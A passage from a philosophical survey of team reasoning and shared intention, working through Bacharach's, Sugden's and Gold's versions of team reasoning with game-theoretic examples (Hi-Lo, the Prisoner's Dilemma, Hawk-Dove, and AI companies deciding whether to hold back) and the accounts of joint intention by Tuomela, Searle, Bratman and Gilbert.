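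Other theorists propose different triggers. Nicholas Bardsley suggests that differences between the players' payoffs within an outcome make people think as individuals, and that outcomes that are better for everyone make them think collectively. Daniel Zizzo and Jonathan Tan measure "game harmony", whose simplest version is the correlation between the players' payoffs across all the outcomes. Hi-Lo scores 1, the fishing game from the first section scores −0.8, and Aumann's stag hunt scores about −0.3. On this measure the stag hunt looks more like a conflict than a shared project, although neither hunter can gain by deserting the other. Karpus and Gold also point out that the measure leaves out how much people could gain by cooperating. A Hi-Lo game scores 1 whether the better prize is a pound or a million pounds, but Bacharach would expect people to think as a team more readily for the million.

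### Choosing to join

Sugden holds that a person chooses whether to join a team. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes his view that a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it. He adds that a person can see herself as a member only if she has some confidence that the others see themselves as members too. This confidence is what he means by assurance, and it can come from public acts of commitment or from long experience of how people in a population behave.

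Even if Ann sees herself as a member of the group, she still has to decide whether to endorse team reasoning. She makes this commitment on her own, but it doesn't require her to do anything until she is assured that the others have made it too. Bacharach's team reasoner adopts the group's goal and may cooperate with someone who defects. Sugden's team reasoner is ready to do her part, but need not want to pursue the group's goal if the others don't reciprocate.

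This makes Sugden's members harder to exploit, but it also makes teams harder to start. If Ann and Bob each need confidence in the other before joining, both may wait. The problem resembles the circle in Hi-Lo, where each player had to predict the other before choosing. A history of cooperating can break the circle. Strangers would need a public act that each can take as a sign of what the other will do, and such acts are not always convincing, as Aumann argued about promises in the stag hunt.

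Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks Ann can work out from her goals whether she should join the team, because she first has to settle whose goals she is pursuing.

Hurley, who wanted people to choose the best available unit of agency, disagreed. In 2005 she argued that Ann can recognize, as an individual, that a group she belongs to could achieve outcomes she prefers to any she could achieve alone. If she does, acting as part of that group is rational for the same reason as using any other good means to her ends.

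Gold sees a problem with Hurley's view on either of two readings. If Hurley means that we should judge units of agency by each individual's own goals, we need some reason to let those goals decide the matter once we accept that groups can be agents. Or she may mean that morality gives everyone the same goals, as in Regan's cooperative utilitarianism, where everyone aims at the greatest overall good. The theory is then about what is morally right, but many of its supporters wanted a theory of rational choice.

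People may belong to a family, a profession and a nation that make conflicting demands on them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that morality requires them to reconcile these demands by identifying with a community that includes all these groups. She takes this community to be Kant's Kingdom of Ends, an ideal community of all rational beings who treat one another as ends in themselves. She admits that she has no argument that rationality also requires this identification.

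David Gauthier has tried to supply such an argument. He claims that rational people who interact should follow a single set of directions that is efficient and divides the gains fairly. Each person's directions depend on the others accepting theirs. He argues that people could agree to this as part of a society that benefits them all. Karpus and Gold reply that this doesn't explain why Ann should follow her directions when she could do better by ignoring them. Gauthier concedes that he has not yet connected his social morality to rational choice.

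### Browne's objection

Katharine Browne thinks these difficulties reveal a gap in the whole theory. In *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), she says that theorists have explained what a person should do as a member of a team, but not whether it is rational to become one. A reason for the team is not automatically a reason for Ann. Browne argues that Hurley fails to fill the gap, because Hurley does not show that people have to become team members to get the benefits of coordination in Hi-Lo.

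Assurance makes the problem worse. If Ann has good reason to think that Bob will choose high, she can choose high as an individual because it is her best reply. In Hi-Lo, she only needs to think it more than one-third likely that he will. She needs far more confidence in the stag hunt, but the argument is the same. If she has enough assurance, she doesn't need to join a team, and if she lacks it, joining may be rash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no amount of confidence in Bob gives Ann an individual reason to cooperate, so team reasoning would make a real difference. But that is also the game in which she can gain most easily by letting Bob join and staying out herself.

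Jakob Schönhuber raises a related objection to Sugden. He argues that Ann can have access to both her own preferences and the group's. She might work out what would be best for the team and then not do it, because a team's existence doesn't by itself give her a reason to act on its goal. To act on that goal, she would need to trust that the others will act on their team reasoning too. This challenges Gold and Sugden's claim that Ann cannot reason from both points of view at once. In a 1997 paper, Bacharach had already considered a person who sees a problem both ways. This person still has to judge the outcomes from one point of view or the other, and she cooperates if doing so is best for the team and no worse for her than what individual reasoning would recommend.

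The most direct reply is that the objection assumes what it should prove. Bardsley points out that "should I ask what I am to do, or what we are to do?" is already asked from the point of view of an "I". Individual reasoning has no answer to the same challenge. Ann can use it to work out how to achieve her own goals, but not why she should think of herself as an agent separate from Bob. This reply seems right, but it shows only that Ann makes no mistake in logic by joining the team, and if she is hesitating, she makes none by staying out either.

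A better reply to the argument from assurance is that Ann's assurance needs a basis. If she expects Bob to choose high because he thinks as part of the team, her assurance depends on team reasoning even if she does not use it herself. If Bob also reasons as an individual and is waiting to see what Ann will do, she has no basis yet for confidence in him. Habit could provide one, since two people who have always chosen high can carry on without ever thinking "we". So individual reasoning is probably enough where people have a track record, and team reasoning matters most in new situations, where assurance is scarcest.

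If the team aims only at mutual advantage, meaning outcomes that leave each member better off than she could make herself alone, then Ann has a good individual reason to want the team to exist and succeed. But she doesn't yet have a good individual reason to do her part if the others will do theirs anyway.

In *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, Duijf (2021) challenges the consensus among team reasoning theorists and asks whether team reasoning can be unified with theories in which people care about equality and fairness. If the two can be unified, part of the puzzle of why people join a team becomes a more familiar question about what they care about. Hi-Lo would still need a separate explanation, because, as Gold and Sugden argued, a dislike of inequality doesn't explain it.

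Bacharach's supporters can accept that there is no general reason to join. On his view, people come to see some problems as "ours", and the theory then explains what it is rational for them to do. This position is coherent, and it is enough for predicting behaviour or encouraging cooperation. But it offers no argument against a person who fully understands the game and still sees it only as a problem for herself.

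### When members disagree about what is best

Even people who have all joined can go wrong if they have different ideas of U. In the lopsided fishing game, suppose Ann and Bob both sincerely think as a team, but Ann wants the highest average and Bob wants mutual advantage. Ann concludes that she should overfish while Bob holds back, and Bob concludes that they should both hold back. Each does what they think is their part, so Ann gets 5 and Bob gets nothing. Ann doesn't think she has cheated, but Bob can't tell her apart from someone who has.

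If Ann and Bob swap objectives, the problem disappears. Bob now wants the highest average and holds back because he thinks the team needs his sacrifice. Ann holds back because she now wants mutual advantage, and they both get 2. Whether a disagreement about the objective does harm therefore depends on who holds which view, and people may not discover the disagreement until someone has been hurt.

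The schema avoids this by requiring common knowledge of U and of which profile maximizes it. Talking can reveal a disagreement, and a publicly adopted plan can settle what each person should do even if they still disagree about which objective is right. But Ann and Bob have to agree on the plan, and each can object to one that follows the other's objective. None of these theories gives them a neutral way to choose between the objectives.

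Their situation is harder still if no plan leaves everyone better off. Roussel and colleagues model a leading and a lagging AI state, and find that the leader sometimes prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race. If a joint pause would leave the laggard worse off than it could be by acting alone, a team that aims at mutual advantage cannot recommend the pause. A team that aims at the highest average payoff might recommend it, but the laggard would have to bear a loss for the sake of the others, and could reasonably ask why it should belong to that team.

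## Acting when only some people reason as a team

Simple team reasoning works only if it is common knowledge that everyone in the group identifies with the group. In many groups, only some people do. Gold and Sugden therefore distinguish S, the whole group that team reasoners identify with, from T, the team, which consists of the people in S who identify with S. If Ann thinks of herself and Bob as a pair while Bob thinks only of himself, S contains both of them but T contains only Ann.

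What Ann should do then depends on whether she knows who is outside the team and whether she is willing to act without assurance that the others will do their parts.

### When members know who is outside the team

Regan's rule, that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, covers the case where the members of T know who the non-members are and what they will do. Bacharach called this restricted team reasoning. Gold and Sugden set it out as follows:

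1. I belong to T.
2. Everyone in T identifies with S, and this is common knowledge among them.
3. Everyone in T wants U to be as high as possible, and this too is common knowledge among them.
4. They also have common knowledge that one combination of their actions makes U higher than any other, given what the non-members do.

*Conclusion: I should do my part in that combination.*

The first premise now places me in the team, because I could belong to S without being one of the people who cooperate. The second and third premises state what the team's members have in common. The members identify with the whole of S, so U still counts the interests of people who are not cooperating. In Regan's own theory, S is everyone and U measures the overall good. The fourth premise takes the non-members' behaviour as fixed, and the members do the best they can given that behaviour.

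Restricted team reasoning can require a member to cooperate with someone she knows is a free rider. In the fishing game from the first section, Ann raises the average payoff from 2 to 2.5 if she holds back while Bob overfishes. If U is the average payoff, restricted team reasoning therefore requires her to hold back even when she knows he will overfish.

It gives the opposite answer in the game with individual payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, where the average payoff, U, is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. If Ann knows that Bob will defect, she should defect too, because cooperating alone would lower U from 6 to 5. The answer therefore depends on whether cooperating alone raises or lowers U.

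Whether the team should ask Ann to hold back while Bob overfishes also depends on the choice of U. A team that aimed at mutual advantage would not ask this of her, since she would get 1 when she could guarantee herself 2. Regan can accept her sacrifice because his theory is about what morality requires. Someone who joined the team for a benefit that everyone would share would find it harder to accept.

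### When nobody knows who else is on the team

More often, Ann can't tell whether Bob thinks as part of the team. Bacharach's circumspect team reasoning deals with this by assuming that each person in S has the same probability, ω (omega), of being a member of T, independently of the others.

Since the members don't know who else is in T, they can't choose a combination of actions for T alone. They choose a team plan instead, which gives one action for each person in S and applies to whoever turns out to be a member. Gold and Sugden call this a protocol. The reasoning then runs:

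1. I belong to T.
2. Everyone in T identifies with S.
3. Everyone in T wants U to be as high as possible.
4. One team plan makes the expected value of U higher than any other, given what non-members do.

*Conclusion: I should do my part in that plan.*

The last three premises have to be T-conditional common knowledge, meaning common knowledge among the members, whoever they are. Gold and Sugden compare it to an underground political organization in which each member knows only a few of the others. Everyone who joins takes an oath and learns that every other member has taken it too. Each member therefore knows what all the others have sworn, including those she doesn't know, and knows that they know the same about her.

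The members identify with S even though they may be the only ones who do. They don't identify with T because, in Bacharach's theory, identification is a psychological response to the situation and comes before there is a team. If Ann had to identify with the people who identify, she would first have to know who they were, and so would everyone else, which would lead to an infinite regress.

The fourth premise also requires the members to know ω. Bacharach supposed that someone who comes to see a problem as "ours" also gets a sense of how likely other people are to see it that way. This is convenient, but it isn't clear why everyone should arrive at the same estimate.

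In an earlier, more general version of the theory (Bacharach 1999), a person might reason for any of several teams, including a team consisting only of herself. *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency* (Pacuit and Roy 2010) defines this version formally. Each person acts for exactly one team at a time, and everyone starts with the same probabilities about who is acting for which team. These probabilities are assigned to combinations of memberships, so one person's membership can be evidence about another's.

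### How large ω has to be for two people

Take the game with team payoffs of 8, 6 and 5 again, and suppose that anyone who is not on the team defects. The plan "both cooperate" then has three possible results:

| Who is on the team | Probability | U |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | ω² | 8 |
| One player | 2ω(1 − ω) | 5 |
| Neither player | (1 − ω)² | 6 |

Multiplying each value of U by its probability and adding up gives:

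8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²

The plan "both defect" gives 6 for certain, so cooperation is better if 4ω² is more than 2ω, that is, if ω is more than one half. A plan for only one of them to cooperate gives 5ω + 6(1 − ω) = 6 − ω, which is always worse than both defecting.

Gold and Sugden give a general formula for games in which cooperating alone makes the group worse off. It uses a scale on which U is 1 when both cooperate, 0 when both defect, and *u* when only one cooperates. Cooperation is the best plan when ω is at least 2*u*/(2*u* − 1). Here *u* is −½, which again gives one half.

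An altruist who reasons as an individual needs less confidence than this. As shown earlier, she should cooperate in this game if she thinks the chance that Bob will cooperate is more than one in four. If she puts that chance at 40 per cent, she takes it as given and cooperates so that his cooperation won't be wasted. A team reasoner with an ω of 40 per cent chooses what both she and Bob should do. "Both cooperate" gives an expected 5.84 and "both defect" gives 6, so she chooses "both defect".

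The calculation also counts cases in which Bob is on the team and Ann is not, even though Ann knows she is. If she leaves those cases out, cooperating gives 8ω + 5(1 − ω), which is more than 6 when ω is above one-third. One reason to count every case is that the plan has to guide Bob as well as Ann. But a member who knows she is on the team might reasonably prefer the lower threshold of one-third.

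In the fishing game, each person who holds back raises the average whatever the other does, so there is no threshold to pass. Under circumspect team reasoning, Ann should hold back for any ω above zero, even if she is almost certain that Bob will overfish.

Bacharach used this model to explain why cooperation and defection are both common when people play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. If ω is high enough, those who see the problem as "ours" cooperate and the rest defect, and everyone chooses correctly given how they see the problem.

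Those who cooperate may do badly, however, if there are many free riders. In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx (2023) simulated 100 agents on a grid, with each team reasoner using its own estimate of ω. Team reasoning was somewhat viable under slightly favourable conditions, such as a larger share of coordination games, but its success was sensitive to the number and capability of individual reasoners. Results also differ among evolutionary models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which more successful ways of reasoning spread. Noichl and Marx report that team reasoning died out in a model by Amadae and Lempert but appeared stable in a slightly different one by Newton.

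### Acting only with assurance

In simple team reasoning, Ann has assurance about everyone in S as long as she knows that they are rational. Gold and Sugden point out that in the restricted and circumspect versions, she has assurance only about her fellow members of T. She may know that other people in S will act for themselves.

Sugden wanted each member to contribute on the understanding that the others will too. But he could not derive this assurance from the members' rationality, because he does not claim that team reasoning is a valid form of reasoning that every rational person must accept. He treats it as a rule that people may or may not endorse, so Ann could know that Bob is perfectly rational and still not know whether he endorses it.

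He starts instead from what people have reason to believe. Ann has reason to believe something if she can infer it from premises and by rules of inference that she accepts. There is *reciprocal* reason to believe that people in a group will cooperate if each has reason to believe it of the others, each has reason to believe that the others believe it of the rest, and so on. The definition leaves out what Ann believes about her own choice, because she is still trying to settle it. For example, if she and Bob have cooperated every time they have played, she has reason to expect him to cooperate again and to think that he expects the same of her.

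Gold and Sugden write Sugden's version, mutually assured team reasoning, like this:

| Premise | What it adds |
|---|---|
| I am a member of S. | It gives me a part to play. |
| I identify with S and acknowledge U as its objective. | I am ready to pursue U with the others, but I need not want to pursue it without them. |
| There is reciprocal reason to believe in S that every member does the same. | I can expect the others to see themselves as a team with this objective. |
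| There is reciprocal reason to believe in S that every member endorses mutually assured team reasoning and acts on it. | I can expect them to do their parts. |
| There is common reason to believe in S that A is the only profile that makes U as high as possible. | We can all work out the same parts. |

The conclusion is again "I should do my part in A". "Common reason to believe" has the same layers as common knowledge, with reason to believe in place of knowledge.

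The third and fourth premises are about every member of S. If Ann knows that Bob is a free rider, both are false, so she can't use this reasoning to conclude that she should hold back while he overfishes, or that she should overfish too. She has to decide in some other way. The premises also don't include probabilities, so they don't settle what she should do if she is fairly confident in Bob but not certain.

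The fourth premise looks circular, because Ann can use mutually assured team reasoning only if she has reason to believe that Bob uses it, and he can use it only if he has reason to believe the same of her. Gold and Sugden respond by comparing Ann's commitment to this form of reasoning to ratifying an international treaty that takes effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified it. The treaty refers to its own ratification, but this isn't paradoxical. A country that ratifies it is committed immediately but doesn't have to do anything until enough others have made the same commitment.

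The comparison shows that the rule is coherent, but it makes assurance look easier to get than it often is. Countries can count ratifications, but people cannot see whether someone else has privately endorsed a way of reasoning, so they need public commitments or a long record of behaviour. Gold and Sugden illustrate such a record with a population where people generally give directions to strangers who ask. Someone who has seen this many times has evidence that the premises about other people are true.

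A treaty can also come into effect without every country, whereas Sugden's premises cover every member of S. The members could resolve this by defining S more narrowly. If four people can achieve something without a fifth, they can count only themselves as the group and give one another assurance. The fifth may still benefit, but nobody's reasoning depends on a false belief that he will contribute.

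### People who waver between "I" and "we"

These versions of team reasoning divide people into those who identify with the group and those who don't, but someone facing a Prisoner's Dilemma may switch between the two. Smerilli (2010), in *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, argues that Bacharach conflated noticing that a problem can be seen as "ours" with reasoning about it that way. If people can do the first without the second, they can move back and forth between reasoning as individuals and reasoning as a team.

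Bacharach's own remarks about double-crossing seem to require that a person can use the individual and team points of view in a single thought. To fear that Bob will double-cross her, Ann has to imagine that he expects her to cooperate, as a team member would, and plans to take advantage of it as an individual. Her fear is hard to describe in Bacharach's theory, because someone who sees the problem as "ours" simply reasons as "we".

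Smerilli asks whether a solution reached by team reasoning would also satisfy someone reasoning individually, and vice versa. In Hi-Lo, players who reason as a team both choose high, and neither has an individual reason to change. Players who reason individually might both choose low, but they can then see that they would do better together at high. She therefore expects people playing Hi-Lo to move to team reasoning and stay with it. In the fishing game, players who reason as a team both hold back, but each then has an individual reason to overfish. If they reason individually and both overfish, they can see that they would do better together by holding back. Neither way of reasoning is stable in this game, so people may keep switching between them.

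She then makes the chance of switching depend on how strong each temptation is. The joint temptation is how much U would rise if the players moved from the individual solution to the best joint one. The private temptations are how much each player would gain by abandoning the joint solution while the other stuck to it. If the chance of switching in each direction is proportional to the temptation to do so, the share of time a player spends thinking as "we" settles down to:

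joint temptation ÷ (joint temptation + private temptations)

In one of her examples, the best joint outcome gives each player 10 and the individual solution gives each 1, so the joint temptation is 9. A player who abandons the joint outcome gets 20 instead of 10, so each player's private temptation is 10. The three temptations add up to 29, so the players think as "we" 9/29 of the time, or about 31 per cent.

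The probability the formula gives depends on how one combines the two private temptations. For the fishing game, where all the temptations are 1, Smerilli gives one half, which is right if the private temptations are averaged. Adding them, as in her other example, gives one third. The formula is best taken as an illustration of how temptation could matter, and she describes its main assumption as a simplification.

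The model does capture whether the choice that is best for each player is also best for the pair, which game harmony, the correlation between players' payoffs, leaves out. Suppose we change the fishing game so that when only one person holds back, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. The pairs of payoffs are the same as before, so the correlation is still −0.8. But holding back is now best for each player and for the pair, so neither player has a reason to waver.

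Smerilli leaves circumspect team reasoning out of her model to keep it simple, but the two can be combined. In the game with team payoffs of 8, 6 and 5, each player gains 2 by abandoning joint cooperation (10 instead of 8), and the pair gains 2 by leaving joint defection (8 instead of 6). Players then think as "we" one-third of the time if their private temptations are added, or half the time if they are averaged. If we use this share as ω, cooperation is not the better plan in either case, because ω would have to be above one half. The temptation to leave the team can therefore mean that cooperating isn't worthwhile, even for someone who is currently thinking as a member.

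### A constructed example with five companies

In this invented example, five companies are each deciding whether to hold back from building a more capable AI system. Holding back lowers a company's payoff by 1 whatever the others do. If enough companies hold back, each of the five gains 4, including any that carried on. Each company is on the team with probability ω, independently of the others, and a company that isn't on the team carries on. The team aims to maximize the total payoff of all five companies.

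For comparison, consider a company that cares only about its own payoff and expects each of the others to hold back with probability ω.

| How many must hold back | "All hold back" is the best team plan | An individual reasoner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| All five | ω above about 0.71 | ω above about 0.71 |
| At least four | ω between about 0.42 and 0.99 | ω between 0.50 and about 0.92 |

Suppose first that all five must hold back. The plan succeeds only if every company is on the team, which has a probability of ω⁵, and success is worth 5 × 4 = 20 in total. On average, 5ω companies pay the cost of 1. The plan is better than having nobody hold back if:

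20ω⁵ − 5ω > 0, so ω⁴ > ¼, so ω > 0.707

An individual reasoner that holds back loses 1 for certain and gains 4 if all four of the others hold back too. It should therefore hold back if 4ω⁴ − 1 is more than 0, which again means ω⁴ is more than ¼. The team's condition is the same because counting all five companies multiplies the plan's benefits and costs by the same amount. If each member ignores the cases in which it is not on the team, the team's threshold for ω falls only to about 0.65.

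Team reasoning still provides grounds for expecting the others to act, which individual reasoning lacks. An individual reasoner needs an estimate of ω, but has nothing to base it on if the others are all waiting to see what everyone else will do. A team reasoner can expect any fellow member to hold back because that member can work out the same plan. But this doesn't make it any more likely that another company is a member. When one company can undo the result by not holding back, a company needs just as much confidence in each of the others, however it reasons. Even if it is 90 per cent sure that each of the four others will hold back, there is only about a 66 per cent chance that all of them will.

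Now suppose that four are enough. The plan "all hold back" succeeds if at least four companies are on the team, which has a probability of:

ω⁵ + 5ω⁴(1 − ω) = 5ω⁴ − 4ω⁵

The average total payoff is then 20(5ω⁴ − 4ω⁵) − 5ω. Dividing by 5ω shows that this is positive when 20ω³ − 16ω⁴ is greater than 1, which happens once ω exceeds about 0.42.

The team could instead excuse one company and ask the other four to hold back, for an average total of 20ω⁴ − 4ω. Asking all five is better as long as:

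80ω³(1 − ω) > 1

This holds until ω reaches about 0.99, because the fifth company is a useful backup in case one of the others carries on. Above that, a backup is so unlikely to be needed that it is better to excuse one company. There are then five equally good plans, one for each company that could be excused, and the companies can't choose between them by team reasoning alone. They also need some way of settling which company it will be.

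For an individual reasoner, holding back makes a difference only if exactly three of the other four do so. The probability of this is 4ω³(1 − ω), so it should hold back if:

16ω³(1 − ω) > 1

An individual reasoner holds back only when ω is between 0.50 and about 0.92. Below this range, too few of the others are likely to hold back, and above it, enough of them probably will without its help. At an ω of 0.95, therefore, an individual reasoner carries on and relies on the others to hold back, while a team reasoner holds back to protect all five against a single defection.

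The versions of team reasoning also give different recommendations if everyone knows that one particular company will carry on. If all five must hold back for restraint to work, then under restricted team reasoning the other four should not hold back. If four are enough, they should, and each of them gets 3 while the free rider gets 4. Mutually assured team reasoning can't recommend this to the five as a group, but it can recommend it to the four if they treat themselves as the whole group and have assurance about one another.

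These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that memberships are independent. If the same event could bring several companies onto the team, a company's own membership is some evidence that the others are members too. When all five must hold back, the plan is worth following if a member can put the chance that the other four are all members above one in four, whether or not memberships are independent. If either all the companies are on the team or none is, a member can be certain that the others are members, and the plan is worth following even if ω is small. Something that moves all five companies at once, such as a warning they all find convincing, could therefore do more for restraint than persuading each separately.

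## What it is to intend something together

Ann can use team reasoning to work out what to do when she has to choose, but many joint plans also have to last. If she and Bob decide together not to overfish, they have to keep to that all season, and either of them could reconsider on any morning. Theories of shared intention describe the state people are in once they have decided to do something together, so they may explain why people stick to a plan that nobody can enforce.

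The philosopher John Searle imagines some people in a park. In one case it starts to rain, and each of them runs to the same shelter. In another they are dancers, and running to the shelter is part of their performance. Only the dancers are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that Searle puts the difference down to what the people intend, since they move in exactly the same way in both cases.

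Most theories look for an intention in each participant, because people who act together are usually committed to what they are doing. The dancers may make up a group that has an intention of its own, but this wouldn't show that each dancer is committed, since someone can belong to a group without caring about its aims. The encyclopedia's example is a graduate student whose research the United States funds to win the space race, and who only wants a career and a mortgage.

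### Individual intentions and mutual beliefs

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed in 1988 that a we-intention, one person's intention that "we" do something, consists of ordinary intentions and beliefs. Gold and Sugden summarize the conditions for a group of two. If Ann and Bob are pushing a car, Ann has a we-intention to push it when:

1. She intends to do her part.
2. She believes that Bob will do his.
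3. She believes that Bob believes she will do hers, and so on.

*Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson 2017) quotes a fuller version from Tuomela's later books. In that version, Ann has to intend her part *as* her part of the joint action, and she intends it partly because she believes enough people will do theirs for the action to succeed.

On this account, Ann keeps pushing because of her own intention, supported by what she believes about Bob. The conditions don't include any obligation to him. If she stops believing that he will push, she loses her reason to carry on, so a false rumour about Bob could end the plan.

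Searle objected that people can meet these conditions without acting together. Suppose all the graduates of a business school have learned from Adam Smith that people help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to get rich as her part in helping humanity, and believes that the others will do the same. They meet the conditions, but each is just pursuing her own career. Adding that each must intend to do her part in something cooperative would make the account circular, because it was supposed to explain what cooperation is.

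### Searle's we-intention

Searle concluded that a we-intention is a basic kind of attitude that can't be built out of ordinary intentions, although it still exists in one person's mind. In his example, Jones and Smith are making a hollandaise sauce, with Jones stirring while Smith pours. Jones can't make the sauce just by stirring, and he doesn't control Smith's pouring. Searle describes Jones's intention as "We intend to make the sauce by means of me stirring" and compares it to intending to fire a gun by means of pulling the trigger.

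Jones therefore has a reason to keep stirring as long as he has the we-intention, because stirring is his means of carrying it out. But this commits him only to his own intention, and Searle accepts that Jones could have it even if he were hallucinating and Smith did not exist. Two people's we-intentions may also fail to match. One friend may think that "we" are going to the beach this afternoon, while the other thinks that "we" are working in the library. According to the encyclopedia, Searle does not say how people's we-intentions must be related for them to share an intention. His theory therefore explains little about what would hold two people to the same plan.

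### Bratman's interlocking plans

Michael Bratman begins with the role of intentions in planning. Once Ann intends to go to New York, she should find a way of getting there, rule out anything that would prevent it, and not reconsider without a good reason. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) uses these ordinary demands of rationality to explain how people share an intention.

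Bratman deals with small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, such as two friends walking together down Fifth Avenue. A stranger happens to walk beside them at the same pace, and all three take care not to bump into one another. He lists seven conditions that distinguish the friends' relation to each other from their relation to the stranger.

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
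|---|---|
| Each intends that the two of them walk. | Neither would plan for the walk as a joint activity. |
| Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. | Each might plan to drag the other along, like a mafioso who says "we are going for a walk". |
| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together. | On a trip, one might trick the other into taking the train when the other wants to drive. |
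| Each is at least slightly disposed to help the other. | One might walk on when the other stumbled. |
| Each person's intention lasts only if the other's does. | One might carry on regardless of whether the other still wanted to. |
| Each adjusts to the other in ways that keep the walk going. | They might adjust only to thwart each other, like soldiers fighting to the death. |
| All of this is common knowledge. | They could not rely on it in planning the walk together. |

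Bratman claims that these conditions are enough for a shared intention, but allows that people might share one in other ways. The friends can have different reasons for walking. The encyclopedia gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, although each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

According to Bratman, people stick to the plan mainly because they need to keep their own plans consistent. If Ann intends that she and Bob travel by plans that suit them both, she contradicts herself by booking a train he can't take. Nobody has to enforce this. But this constrains Ann only while she has the intention, and she may come to have good reasons for dropping it.

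Moral obligations often also help hold people to a shared intention. People who act together tend to give each other assurances and rely on them, and Bratman agrees that it is then usually wrong to let the other person down. But he denies that a shared intention requires such obligations. Two fans of Ayn Rand could sing together after each has told the other "no obligations", and an audience may break into applause without promising anyone anything.

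### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert disagrees with Bratman about this. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), she argues that sharing an intention means having a joint commitment to intend something "as a body". People make this commitment together by openly expressing that they are ready to be committed with the others, and none of them can cancel it alone.

People can come to intend something together quite casually. In one of Gilbert's examples, Gina asks Harry, "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and he says, "Sure." People may not need to agree explicitly. In another example, someone tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details.

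Gilbert's best-known example is a walk that Jack and Sue take together. If Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue to walk at a pace she can manage. Only Sue can release him from this obligation.

Of the four accounts, Gilbert's gives people the strongest claims on one another. If Ann changes her mind halfway through the fishing season, she is still committed, and Bob has the standing to tell her so. He doesn't need a court or anyone's permission. But he can count only on being able to rebuke her, and a rebuke may not move someone who doesn't care what he thinks.

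Many philosophers find Gilbert's conditions too strong, since it seems a person can sometimes leave a shared activity without the others' consent. Bratman also argues that people can share an intention to do something so wrong that nobody could be obliged to do it. If two men are raiding a village, for example, one isn't entitled to complain that the other isn't doing his share of the pillaging. Gilbert replies that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral ones, so they exist even in this case, and even when one person has coerced the other into taking part. Bratman thinks that insisting on such obligations can be a bluff.

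Another difficulty is that Gilbert treats joint commitment as a basic notion, so it is hard to tell whether it explains these obligations or only names them. But the disagreement may not matter much in practice for legitimate plans that people have come to rely on. Gilbert and Bratman would both expect Ann to have an obligation to Bob, though they differ over where it comes from and whether she could ever end it on her own.

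### The Hawk-Dove objection

Gold and Sugden argue that Tuomela and Miller, Searle, and Bratman have trouble distinguishing shared intentions from ordinary Nash equilibria. Their example is Hawk-Dove, a game in which two people come into conflict over something valuable. A "dove" offers to share but backs down if the other tries to take everything. A "hawk" demands everything and is ready to fight for it.

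| Hawk-Dove | Bob plays dove | Bob plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann plays hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose it is common knowledge that people in Ann's position almost always play hawk and people in Bob's almost always play dove. Ann expects Bob to play dove, so she plays hawk and gets 3 instead of 2. Bob expects her to play hawk, so he plays dove and gets 0 instead of −5. Each intends an action, expects the other's action and knows the other expects theirs. This seems to satisfy Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but Ann is taking everything while Bob gives way to avoid a fight.

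The same problem arises when two people overfish in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each intends to overfish and expects the other to, but they don't share an intention to ruin the fishery.

Tuomela and Miller have some defence because they limit their account to joint actions, in which each person acts so that the group will succeed. Abraham Sesshu Roth makes a similar point on their behalf in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, where he says that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't see themselves as doing their parts in anything. Gold and Sugden accept that this may deal with the Prisoner's Dilemma, but think it unclear how it excludes Hawk-Dove. Searle can say that Ann and Bob are not cooperating towards a collective goal. But he doesn't analyse cooperation or collective goals, so his answer works only if we already know which cases are cooperative.

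Bratman has a better reply. He never meant equilibrium and common knowledge to be enough for shared intention, since both hold between the friends and the stranger on Fifth Avenue. The stranger expects the friends to keep walking and adapts to that, but he doesn't intend them to, and might even be looking for a way to stop them. Similarly, Bob expects Ann to take everything in Hawk-Dove but has no wish to help her, because he would get 2 instead of 0 if she played dove.

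Gold and Sugden object that Bratman relies on an intuitive idea of what it is for people to respond to each other cooperatively. They propose looking at how people formed their intentions. Suppose Ann reasons that hawk will almost certainly bring her 3 and dove 2, and that she prefers 3. This is individual reasoning, so her intention to play hawk is an individual one. If she had instead asked what she and Bob should do, with the average payoff as the team's objective, she would have chosen her part in "both play dove". That gives an average of 2, compared with 1.5 when only one plays hawk and −5 when both do. Her intention to play dove would then be collective because it came from team reasoning.

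This proposal also gives Searle much of what he wanted. The intention is still in Ann's mind, but "we" is an essential part of the reasoning that led to it.

Bratman seems to differ most from Gold and Sugden over Hi-Lo. Suppose Ann and Bob have chosen high together for years, each reasoning as an individual. Each wants the other to succeed, would help if necessary and knows that the other feels the same. They could meet all of Bratman's conditions, but their intentions would not be collective by Gold and Sugden's test. Two strangers who used team reasoning once, in separate rooms and with no continuing plan, would pass that test. So how people formed an intention may be a poor guide to whether they will keep to it.

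Bratman makes a related point in a 2014 book. According to *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science), he thinks we have to know what shared intentions do before we can ask which kinds of reasoning may produce them.

Tuomela also objected that people can come to share an intention spontaneously, without reasoning about it first. Jake and Kirsten's exchange of glances looks like an example. Gold's reply about the drivers who pull over for an ambulance applies here too, that team reasoning can show why a response makes sense even if nobody consciously worked it out. This is a fair answer if the theory is meant to explain why Jake and Kirsten's choice is rational. It is less convincing if the theory is meant to test whether they share an intention, because the test then depends on reasoning that may never have happened.

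### Intending what others must settle

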